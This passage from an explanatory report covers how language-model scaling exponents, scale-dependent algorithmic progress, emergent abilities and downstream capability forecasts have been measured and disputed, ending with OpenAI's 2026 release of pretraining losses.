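An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes text one token at a time and carries information forward in a fixed-size memory. A transformer can directly use every earlier token in the passage. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) trained both designs at a range of sizes to see whether the transformer's advantage depends on scale.

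### The experiments

The LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and the transformers 1.6 to 29 million. The team trained all of them on the same web text and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. One kind of transformer had the usual modern features, and the other used older forms of four of them: the activation function, the normalization, the way the network encodes word order, and the learning-rate schedule. The team took the lowest loss at each level of compute, subtracted a loss floor of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the result.

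| Design | Scaling exponent | Constant A |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |
| Older-style transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, and the LSTM's is clearly lower. In a separate comparison of two optimizers, AdamW and the older SGD, the exponents also differed little.

The team also ran ablations, changing one feature at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Most changes saved little compute. A newer activation function gave a compute-equivalent gain of 1.17, a newer encoding of word order gave 1.44, and AdamW gave 1.67 over SGD. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains for the four older features predicts a 3.55-fold saving, but restoring all four together gave only a 1.33-fold saving. For the whole path from LSTM to modern transformer, multiplying the gains predicts 21.7,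 but the measured gain was 7.9. Multiplying the savings claimed in separate papers will therefore probably overestimate progress.

### A gain that grows with compute

The figure of 7.9 applies to a fairly easy target, a loss of 5.3. For a loss of 4.4, the LSTM needed 29 times as much compute as the transformer.

The two exponents explain the increase. Suppose a transformer trained with compute C_T and an LSTM trained with compute C_L reach the same reducible loss:

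39.7 × C_L^(−0.067) = 86.2 × C_T^(−0.093)

Solving for C_L and dividing by C_T gives the compute-equivalent gain:

C_L/C_T = (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.067) × C_T^(0.093/0.067 − 1)

The first factor is constant, and the second is C_T^0.39, so the gain rises about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. If the exponents were equal, the second factor would be 1 and the gain would be the same at every scale.

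| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6 × 10^15 | 6 |
| 10^17 | 4 × 10^18 | 37 |
| 10^19 | 2 × 10^21 | 220 |
| 10^21 | 1 × 10^24 | 1,300 |
| 10^23 | 8 × 10^26 | 7,900 |

These figures use the published constants, which are rounded, so they differ slightly from the measured gains. Only the first two rows are close to the scale of the experiments.

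The same arithmetic applies to small differences in slope. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from older to modern transformers as constant. If the 0.004 difference between the two transformers' exponents is real and persists, that gain doubles over seven orders of magnitude.

### The gain from Chinchilla's allocation

An improvement can save a larger share of compute at larger scales even when the exponent of the best possible curve does not change. Developers who followed the 2020 advice on dividing compute between model size and data fell further behind the optimum as they used more compute. Gundlach and colleagues assume that Chinchilla's original formula is true, calculate the loss that the 2020 allocation would produce, and compare how much compute the 2020 and optimal allocations need to reach it. By their formula, the optimal allocation reduces the compute needed by a factor of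 about 1.0 at 10^19 FLOP, 1.9 at 10^21 and 7.3 at 10^23.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, had made a similar calculation and found a gain of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and 4 for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM's developers, like GPT-3's, stayed close to the 2020 advice. For many other models, nobody knows which rule the developers followed, so the historical saving is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake lasted until 2022 partly because it made little difference until training runs became very large, which fits the formula.

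Gundlach and colleagues then combined these results to estimate the total progress made from 2012 to 2023 at a scale of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. They expressed each change as a share of the logarithm of the total, because the gains multiply.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the 2020 allocation | 352 | 72% |
| 2020 allocation to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
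| All other changes counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the log gain. The last group includes a twofold gain, taken from other studies, for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The total excludes data and tokenizers because the team considered the published estimates for them too uncertain. At 10^16 FLOP, the team estimates that total progress was only about 20-fold.

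The total of 3,360 is a rough figure. When the team varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% either way, a change of less than 0.007, and held the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress across that range.

### Estimates from historical models

Most estimates of algorithmic progress come from comparing published models instead of training new ones. Ho and colleagues collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known losses on Wikipedia articles or Penn Treebank, an older standard text collection. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which the effectiveness of each parameter and token grows at a constant yearly rate. In their preferred fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.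 They calculated that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to using about 22,000 times as much compute.

They called this extrapolation naive. Nothing in their data showed a saving of even 10,000-fold, and they warned that some innovations might help only at large scale. Their preferred fit gives every model the same exponents, so if transformers have a steeper curve, the difference has to show up elsewhere in the fit, such as in yearly progress. They also tried versions in which the exponents changed over time, and those predicted held-out models about as well, so the historical record alone isn't enough to tell whether the curve moved or steepened. They separately estimated that the transformer brought a gain of 7.2, which barely depends on scale, compared with 352 in the later reconstruction.

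The reconstruction falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, even though it starts two years earlier. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, an error in their exponents or many small innovations could explain the difference.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a different problem with the 2024 fit, which assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Some have better methods than others, and they choose how much data to use with their own methods in mind. If developers with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes too much of the improvement to data and understates algorithmic progress. If better methods let developers use less data, the fit overstates it.

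The bias could be large. Ho and colleagues estimated a data exponent of 0.04, while experiments that hold the method fixed give about 0.37. The rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so Whitfill's first-pass estimate is that the 2024 study overstated the rate about ninefold. With the corrected rate, the halving time would rise from 8.4 months to more than six years and, because yearly progress compounds, the 22,000-fold saving would shrink to about threefold.

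That is probably too harsh. Whitfill says the exponents could differ for many other reasons and that the direction of the bias is hard to know. Ho and colleagues had given another possible reason for their low exponents, which is that most of their models fall in a range of compute where the 2020 and 2022 laws have similar slopes.

A later estimate replaced loss with benchmark scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They modelled a system's score as

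score = k × ln(training compute) + b

k measures how much the score rises with compute, and b rises as methods improve. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

The estimated yearly saving depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family's k of 0.20 gives about fourfold a year, and Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 gives about twentyfold. Across all three families, the estimates range from 1 to 50. The researchers add that better methods might change k itself, so the yearly saving could be larger at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. They assumed the saving was the same at both scales because they lacked the data to test this.

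Other estimates are in the same broad range. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) infers 3.5-fold a year from METR's time horizons. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, including training after pretraining, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. At the low end, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a forecasting model, includes a rate of about 1.09-fold a year (2.6-fold over eleven years), which excludes the scale-dependent changes.

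The table below compares their effect on a forecast, using the earlier example of an exponent of 0.05 and training compute that grows fivefold a year.

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly saving | Years to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-independent changes only | 1.09-fold | 8.2 |
| Reconstruction from experiments | 2.1-fold | 5.9 |
| Losses of 231 models | 2.7-fold | 5.3 |
| Time horizons | 3.5-fold | 4.8 |
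| Benchmark scores | 6-fold | 4.1 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 3.5 |

The spread of almost five years is larger than the effect of lowering the exponent from 0.05 to 0.04. The first row understates past progress at fixed compute because it leaves out the transformer entirely, and even the smallest transformers beat LSTMs severalfold.

### Spending recorded as invention

Each row of that table assumes that methods improve with time and that the saving is the same at every scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise gives a yearly rate of two- to sixfold without adjusting for scale. But if the saving grows with compute, part of that rate comes from using more compute. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in size, as compute grows 4.1-fold a year. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs rises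 63% a year even though the method never changes, while they remain twice as efficient as ordinary transformers throughout.

The choice of reference also matters in real data. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to match an older model's performance halved every 5.9 months for GPT-2 and every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, another model from 2019.

A forecaster who overlooks this can count the same progress twice. Suppose compute grows 4.1-fold a year and developers keep using the same transformer, with its exponent of 0.093. The reducible loss then halves in 5.3 years. Measuring compute in LSTM units gives the same result. By the formula above, the transformer's gain over LSTMs grows about 1.7-fold a year, so effective compute in LSTM units grows 7.1-fold a year. With the LSTM exponent of 0.067, the loss again halves in 5.3 years. But a forecaster who combines the 7.1-fold growth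 with the transformer exponent gets 3.8 years, which is a year and a half too short, because the steeper exponent already includes the efficiency gain. This error can arise in any timeline model that takes its exponent from transformers and its rate of algorithmic progress from comparisons that reach back to LSTMs.

The two accounts also differ on what would happen if compute stopped growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from the first version of the Gundlach study, in which efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the doubling time would have been about 13 months, and nearly all the progress would have come from the single switch to transformers. Forethought also cites studies in which mixture-of-experts gave a 7-fold or 20-fold gain that rose with compute, so the scale-dependent share may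 be larger than 88%.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) accept that the usual model, in which capability is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, is wrong. They summarize the Gundlach results as 1.5-fold progress a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. As an extreme alternative, they describe a world where better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them, so capability stagnates once compute stops growing.

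They also give a reason to doubt that a pause would look like this. Developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. With a fixed compute budget, they would have had more reason to look for methods that work well at small scale, and might have found them. The historical rate of progress at 10^18 FLOP would then understate what researchers could achieve if they were limited to that scale. There is little evidence either way, because leading developers have not faced a lasting limit on compute.

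### Evidence that architecture leaves the exponent alone

Several studies have found that a change of architecture shifts the scaling curve without changing its exponent. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) compared LSTMs with recurrent highway networks, which also process text in sequence, and found that error fell with data at the same exponent for both. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022) found that a single data exponent of 0.285 fitted both transformer translation models and a hybrid that processes the source text with a transformer and generates the translation with an LSTM.

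These results conflict with the Gundlach study less than they seem to. The 2017 comparison included no transformer, and the hybrid in the 2022 study was half transformer. Both studies also measured how error falls with data, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measured how it falls with compute. A 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, is closer to their test and also found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs.

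*Neural Scaling Universality* derives some of its fixed exponents from features of the transformer, such as the way its layers average out one another's errors. It allows for other classes of model with better exponents. The Gundlach results fit that picture quite well, with modern and older transformers in one class and LSTMs in another. If the picture is right, a forecaster could rely on a constant exponent for as long as developers keep using transformers, but not through a change as large as the move from LSTMs to transformers that began in 2017.

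The comparison also depends on which LSTM is used. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain single-layer network, which beat a two-layer version in their tests, and left out later variants. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a modernized LSTM reaches a lower loss than a transformer for the same compute. The low exponent may therefore be due more to the design and training of 2010s LSTMs than to reading text in sequence.

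Tuning is a more serious worry. The fitted exponents have confidence intervals of 0.001 or less, but these intervals cover only the scatter around the fitted line. The team tested eight learning rates at each of eleven model sizes, using short runs, and left most other settings fixed. Lourie and colleagues needed 256 random configurations per size to fit an accurate scaling law. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that thorough tuning at every size could improve the LSTM's scaling. If it helped larger LSTMs most, the gap in exponents would narrow. However, the training passages were only 128 tokens long, and transformers tend to gain more from long passages, so the experiments may understate the transformer's advantage.

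Epoch AI also points out that the conclusions extrapolate a long way, from LSTM runs below 10^17 FLOP to about 10^23 FLOP. It still finds the case for scale dependence fairly persuasive, but doubts that scale dependence explains everything. Capabilities improved over the year before its review without much growth in training compute, and savings that appear only with more compute cannot easily explain that. Epoch AI thinks better data is the likelier cause. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) points to a similar division. At the frontier, the growth in training compute far exceeded the gains from better methods, but among small models better methods mattered much more, and the compute needed for a given benchmark score fell quickly.

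## From smooth loss to sudden abilities: the dispute over emergence

Most forecasts are about what a model will be able to do, such as pass an exam or write working software, and loss matters only as a way to predict that. In 2022 researchers drew attention to tasks where loss seemed to be a poor predictor. Small models did no better than guessing even as their loss improved, and then a larger model did well, a pattern researchers call emergence. If it is real and common, a forecaster could know the loss exponent exactly and still fail to predict an ability before it appeared. Much of the argument since then has been about whether the jumps come from the models or from how researchers score them.

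### Abilities that appeared at a threshold

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of examples. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. The compute at which abilities appeared varied by more than four orders of magnitude:

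| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, with the steps written out | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10^19 |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10^22 |
| Maths word problems, with the steps written out | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1 × 10^23 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

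Word in Context, a test of word meanings, shows how a flat performance trend can mislead. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. They suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute.

The threshold for an ability can vary between models. On MMLU, the exam-style test used in the Chinchilla study, GPT-3 clearly beat guessing only at 175 billion parameters and Gopher only at 280 billion, but Chinchilla did so with 70 billion. Wei and colleagues thought that better training data could also lower a threshold.

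They also saw that the scoring might be partly responsible for the sudden jumps. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, a model can improve for a long time before its score rises. They checked six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling in models that still scored near chance. But they could not tell from this where the score would start to rise sharply. The scoring also seemed an incomplete explanation, because many of their examples were classification tasks, which have no partly correct answers to reward.

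### The arithmetic of all-or-nothing scores

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, developed the point about scoring into a general explanation. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p. If its mistakes are independent, which is only roughly true, it gets all L tokens right with probability p^L. For a ten-token answer:

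| Probability that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Probability that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

As accuracy per token rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the share of perfect ten-token answers rises from about 11% to 60%, while the average number of wrong tokens per answer falls steadily from 2.0 to 0.5. Small tests exaggerate the jump in perfect answers. A model with a 0.1% chance of answering each question perfectly has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test and appearing completely unable to do the task.

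The scaling exponent affects accuracy through the loss on the answer, which is −ln p per token, where p is the probability of getting each token right. The probability of getting all L tokens right is e^(−L × loss), so a model gets half its answers right when the loss per token falls to 0.69/L. The next table is for a model that starts at p = 0.80, assuming that the loss on these answers has no floor and that effective compute grows tenfold a year.

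| Length of answer | Perfect answers today | Years to 50%, exponent 0.15 | Years to 50%, exponent 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 33% | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 10 tokens | 11% | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 20 tokens | 1.2% | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| 40 tokens | 0.01% | 7.4 | 9.2 |

Doubling the length of the answer halves the loss per token the model needs to achieve the same accuracy. That adds 2.0 years to the forecast at the higher scaling exponent and 2.5 years at the lower one.

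These waits are long, which points to a gap in the explanation. Raising accuracy from 11% to 60% on a ten-token answer requires the task loss to fall by a factor of 4.3. With an exponent of 0.15, about what the original Chinchilla fit implies for pretraining loss, that would take 18,000 times the compute, so the rise would not be sudden. Fitting it within a tenfold increase in compute would require an exponent of about 0.64. This does not refute the argument, which needs only the error on the task itself to change smoothly. But the loss on some tasks must fall much faster than pretraining loss, at least for a while, and the pretraining exponent doesn't show which tasks those are.

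Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When answers were four or five digits long, the share that were entirely correct jumped with model size. When the researchers instead scored the same outputs by the number of changes needed to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models performed above chance.

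The researchers used published BIG-Bench results for models they could not query. Only 4 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics appeared in a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, and two of them, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. The jumps of Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer. They also created emergence on purpose, using small networks trained to reconstruct images. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when the researchers counted only the images reconstructed to within a chosen error, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

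"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" concludes that some reported abilities were mirages, but it explicitly does not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. It also raises the problem of multiple comparisons. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes some 90,000 combinations, and a few would look like jumps by chance.

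### Thresholds that survive a change of metric

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found two tests on which a threshold remained even with a smoother metric, which suggests that scoring alone does not explain every threshold. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on one mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted scores on 12 tests against pretraining loss instead of model size.

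Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of size or training time. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of maths word problems), every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores rose gradually.

Du and colleagues rescored the two exam tests, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, with smoother metrics. The probability that models gave to the correct option showed the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but the team argues that this was not progress on the task. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives every option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75, though it is no better at picking the right one. While the models'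 loss was still above the threshold, their Brier scores were falling towards 0.75 but had not dropped below it. Part of the smooth improvement in the Brier score may therefore come from models spreading their probability more evenly across the options.

A loss threshold ties the arrival of an ability directly to the scaling exponent. Du and colleagues combine it with the scaling law for model size when the amount of data is fixed:

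N = N₀ × (η − E)^(−1/α)

Here η is the threshold loss, E is the floor, N₀ and α come from the scaling law, and N is the smallest model that can do better than chance. The same reasoning works for compute. Suppose an ability appears when reducible loss falls to two-thirds of its present level, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. The ability then appears in 3.5 years with an exponent of 0.05, or 4.4 years with an exponent of 0.04. If the threshold were half the present level, an exponent of 0.05 would give 6.0 years. The threshold matters more than the exponent in this example, and a forecaster cannot estimate the threshold from scores that are all at chance.

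The figure of 2.2 applies only to models trained on that mixture of text with that tokenizer. Scores climb gradually after the threshold rather than jumping, so a forecaster who tests models often would have some warning. Du and colleagues add that larger models will not necessarily cross new thresholds.

Other researchers have looked for thresholds that no choice of metric could remove. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. The paper presents this as a very strong counterargument to the mirage explanation. The result is good evidence against the claim that every ability arrives smoothly, but weaker evidence against the claim that abilities are predictable, since anyone who understood the task could work out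 the number of layers in advance. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes that occur together in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Those measures describe the text that small models produce, so they are of little help in predicting when a large model will pass an exam.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

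Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), a group that included all three mirage-paper authors, examined why test scores had remained much harder to predict than loss. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* traced the problem on multiple-choice tests to the incorrect answer options.

A multiple-choice score depends on whether the model gives the right option a higher probability than each of the others. Suppose the right option has a probability of 0.4. If the other three have 0.2 each, the model answers correctly, but if one of them has 0.6, it fails. The loss on the right answer is the same in both cases.

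Scaling up a model can even lower its score while lowering its loss. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.001 and the most likely wrong answer 0.0005, with the rest spread over words that are not among the options. A larger model has learned what an answer should look like, so it gives the right answer 0.01 and the wrong one 0.02. The loss on the right answer falls from 6.9 to 4.6, but the larger model gets the question wrong.

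To find out how much this matters, the team scored five families of public models on twelve benchmarks and calculated how closely the scores on each question correlated with training compute. On ARC-Challenge, which consists of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when scored by the log probability of the right answer. When the researchers rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options added up to one, the share fell to about 40%. Switching from these rescaled probabilities to accuracy weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

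Switching to the Brier score at the end did not help, because it also depends on the wrong answer options. This qualifies the 2023 paper's advice to use continuous metrics for forecasting, since a continuous metric can remove an artificial jump and still be hard to predict.

Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem either, since a shift in probability between two wrong options can change the score on one question without an opposite change on another to cancel it. The team suggests fitting a scaling curve to every option of every question. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, which gives some hope, but for a given probability on the right option, the probability on wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. The team leaves open whether such curves would extrapolate.

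### Predictions tested on larger models

Developers have nevertheless made some good predictions. OpenAI made predictable scaling central to developing GPT-4, released in 2023. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller models trained with about a thousandth of the compute and used it to forecast GPT-4's average log pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. OpenAI also reported that performance on individual problems could get worse with scale while the average improved smoothly. Using log pass rate probably made the forecast easier, but this measure is defined only for problems that a model solves at least occasionally, so the method cannot forecast an ability that smaller models lack altogether.

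Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, ran a more open test. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three public datasets. They first predicted loss from compute, then used the predicted loss L to forecast the average error rate on a set of tasks:

error = M − k × e^(−sL)

M is the error rate of a model with very high loss, and k and s are constants fitted to the data. The team fitted these curves to six small runs and used them to forecast the results of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which took about 20 times as much compute to train as those six runs together. The table shows how far off the predicted error rates were, as a percentage of the true ones.

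| Training data | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.94% |

The forecasts for the average were far better than those for single tasks, probably because errors in opposite directions cancelled. The 0.05% error was probably partly luck. The same method missed by 3.6% for a smaller model trained on more RedPajama text, and when the team left the largest of the six runs out of the fit, the 0.05% error rose to 10.64%. Predicting loss took much less compute, and runs with 300 times less compute were enough to get within 0.7%.

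The choice of tasks also made the test easier. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tasks and kept the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored ten points above chance. This filter is a sensible way to avoid noise, but it removes the tasks on which emergence would show up. They report that adding tasks near chance, such as MMLU, does not invalidate their results. However, a task that stays at chance adds only a constant to the average, so a good forecast of the average doesn't show when scores on that task will start to rise.

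Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined each of the 46 tasks separately. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. The other 28 included tasks with noisy scores, no trend, or a sudden breakthrough. Some showed inverse scaling, in which better models do worse, and others changed direction. In U-shaped scaling, for example, scores fall as models grow and later recover. A forecaster who has seen only the fall will get the direction of the next change wrong, even with a broken power law.

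The trend can also depend on which data researchers use to measure loss. On CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when researchers measured loss on C4 text, but later when they measured it on computer code.

Some of the irregularity comes from the tests themselves. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks that another group had also used, with different prompts and sometimes a different number of answer options. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's. BoolQ seemed to have no trend in one set of results because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. The figure of 39% therefore describes one collection of fairly small models under current testing methods, not the share of all abilities that are predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho say better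 methods might improve it.

The most optimistic results come from Apple researchers, who trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters for *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (December 2025). They skipped loss altogether and predicted accuracy directly from compute:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero. The equation has the same form as the one for answers that must be entirely correct, where the negative log of accuracy equals the answer's length times the loss per token. A longer answer raises A but does not change the exponent α.

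The team fitted the curve to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and tested it on runs up to 6.7 times larger. Its predictions for 12 benchmarks were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 2.5 for a power law with one break, and each formula did better on six of them. The simple law's largest miss was 5.6 points, on maths word problems. Predicting accuracy directly also extrapolated better than predicting loss first and then accuracy, because the errors of the two steps compound.

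These results conflict with the 39% figure less than they appear to. The Apple team used well-known benchmarks and fitted its curves only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, so it too predicted abilities that had already begun to appear. The tests also cover only about 14 months of growth in compute, at a rate of fivefold a year.

### When equal loss means equal ability

Forecasting a model's abilities from its loss assumes that two models with the same loss can do the same things. Du and colleagues found this to be true of transformers trained on one body of text. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested how widely it holds, using more than 6,000 saved versions of models. They compared transformers with Mamba, a design that carries information forward in a compact internal state, and varied the tokenizer, model size, context length and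 optimizer settings. Changing the training data substantially shifted the relation between a model's loss on general text and its loss on the answers to test questions, while the other changes had little effect on it.

For a given dataset, a power law linked the two losses:

task loss − its floor = K × (L − E)^κ

If the loss on general text falls with compute at an exponent of a, the loss on the task falls at an exponent of κ × a. For example, if a is 0.15 and κ is 0.8, the exponent for the task is 0.12. Halving the task's reducible loss then takes about 320 times the compute, compared with about 100 times for general text. If a new dataset changed κ, the task loss would fall at a different rate even if the pretraining exponent stayed the same.

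These results concern the loss on the correct answer, the easiest part of a multiple-choice score to predict. One Mamba model never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, yet its loss on the correct answers followed the curve closely. Lourie and colleagues' 2026 study of small models cites this work for a "perplexity-capability correspondence", meaning that models with the same loss and the same training data have the same capabilities, even if nobody can predict what those are. This claim goes somewhat further than the measurements in *LLMs on the Line*, although Du and colleagues' test scores support it for transformers.

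The condition about data seriously restricts forecasters, because developers keep changing their data. In the first version of their paper, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on C4 had the lowest loss on C4 text but did no better on the tasks than models trained on the other two datasets. A curve through models from different years and laboratories therefore mixes many relations between loss and ability, even without counting the gains from reinforcement learning.

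### From a loss forecast to a capability forecast

The successful predictions concern averages or well-known benchmarks. The tested models had mostly begun to do the tasks already, and the data and training recipe stayed the same. Long-range forecasts usually have none of these advantages. They concern abilities that no current model has, in models whose data and training methods nobody has chosen yet. So even if the loss exponent held for another decade, the capability curve could still bend or start late on some tasks but not others.

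Researchers still disagree about how far better measurement would help. The 2023 mirage paper gives good reasons to award partial credit and use large tests, and both would have shown that some apparent jumps were gradual. The thresholds on MMLU and C-Eval, and the trouble with wrong options, are evidence that these changes aren't always enough. Lourie and colleagues argued in 2026 that carefully chosen metrics reduce the irregularity without eliminating it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail test but improves steadily on a finer one. For a forecaster, the answer depends on whether partial success has any consequences; a program with one wrong line, for example, may not run at all.

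When only complete success counts, a forecaster has to convert the smooth metric back into a pass rate, and the conversion magnifies errors. Suppose forecast per-token accuracy is 0.95, give or take 0.02. For a ten-token answer, the pass rate would be between 48% and 74%, which is still a useful forecast. For a hundred tokens, it would be between 0.07% and 4.8%, a nearly seventyfold range. Partial credit can give early warning that an ability is developing, but for long tasks it leaves the date of reliable success very uncertain.

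## The 2026 bend in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Most measured exponents come from small models because leading developers rarely publish the losses of their large ones. But on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models. The losses fell slowly for more than three years, then quickly in 2026. OpenAI plotted them against time, not compute, so readers cannot tell from the plot whether the bend reflects a higher scaling exponent.

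### The curve and the fit

OpenAI tested every model on the same held-out code from its own codebase. The table gives some of the results. The figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are approximate and come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The others come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss |
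|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

Cotra and Denain, who work at METR, fitted two straight segments to the losses, leaving out the internal model. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor of between four and ten, according to an article on a Swedish news site, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

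The slow segment averages two very different periods. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by less than 0.01 in the two years from GPT-4 to o3. The larger GPT-4.5 was the exception. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 was still close to GPT-4 after almost three years, and that the improvement began with GPT-5.3. The bend therefore looks sharper than it would after a steady decline, because it follows a plateau.

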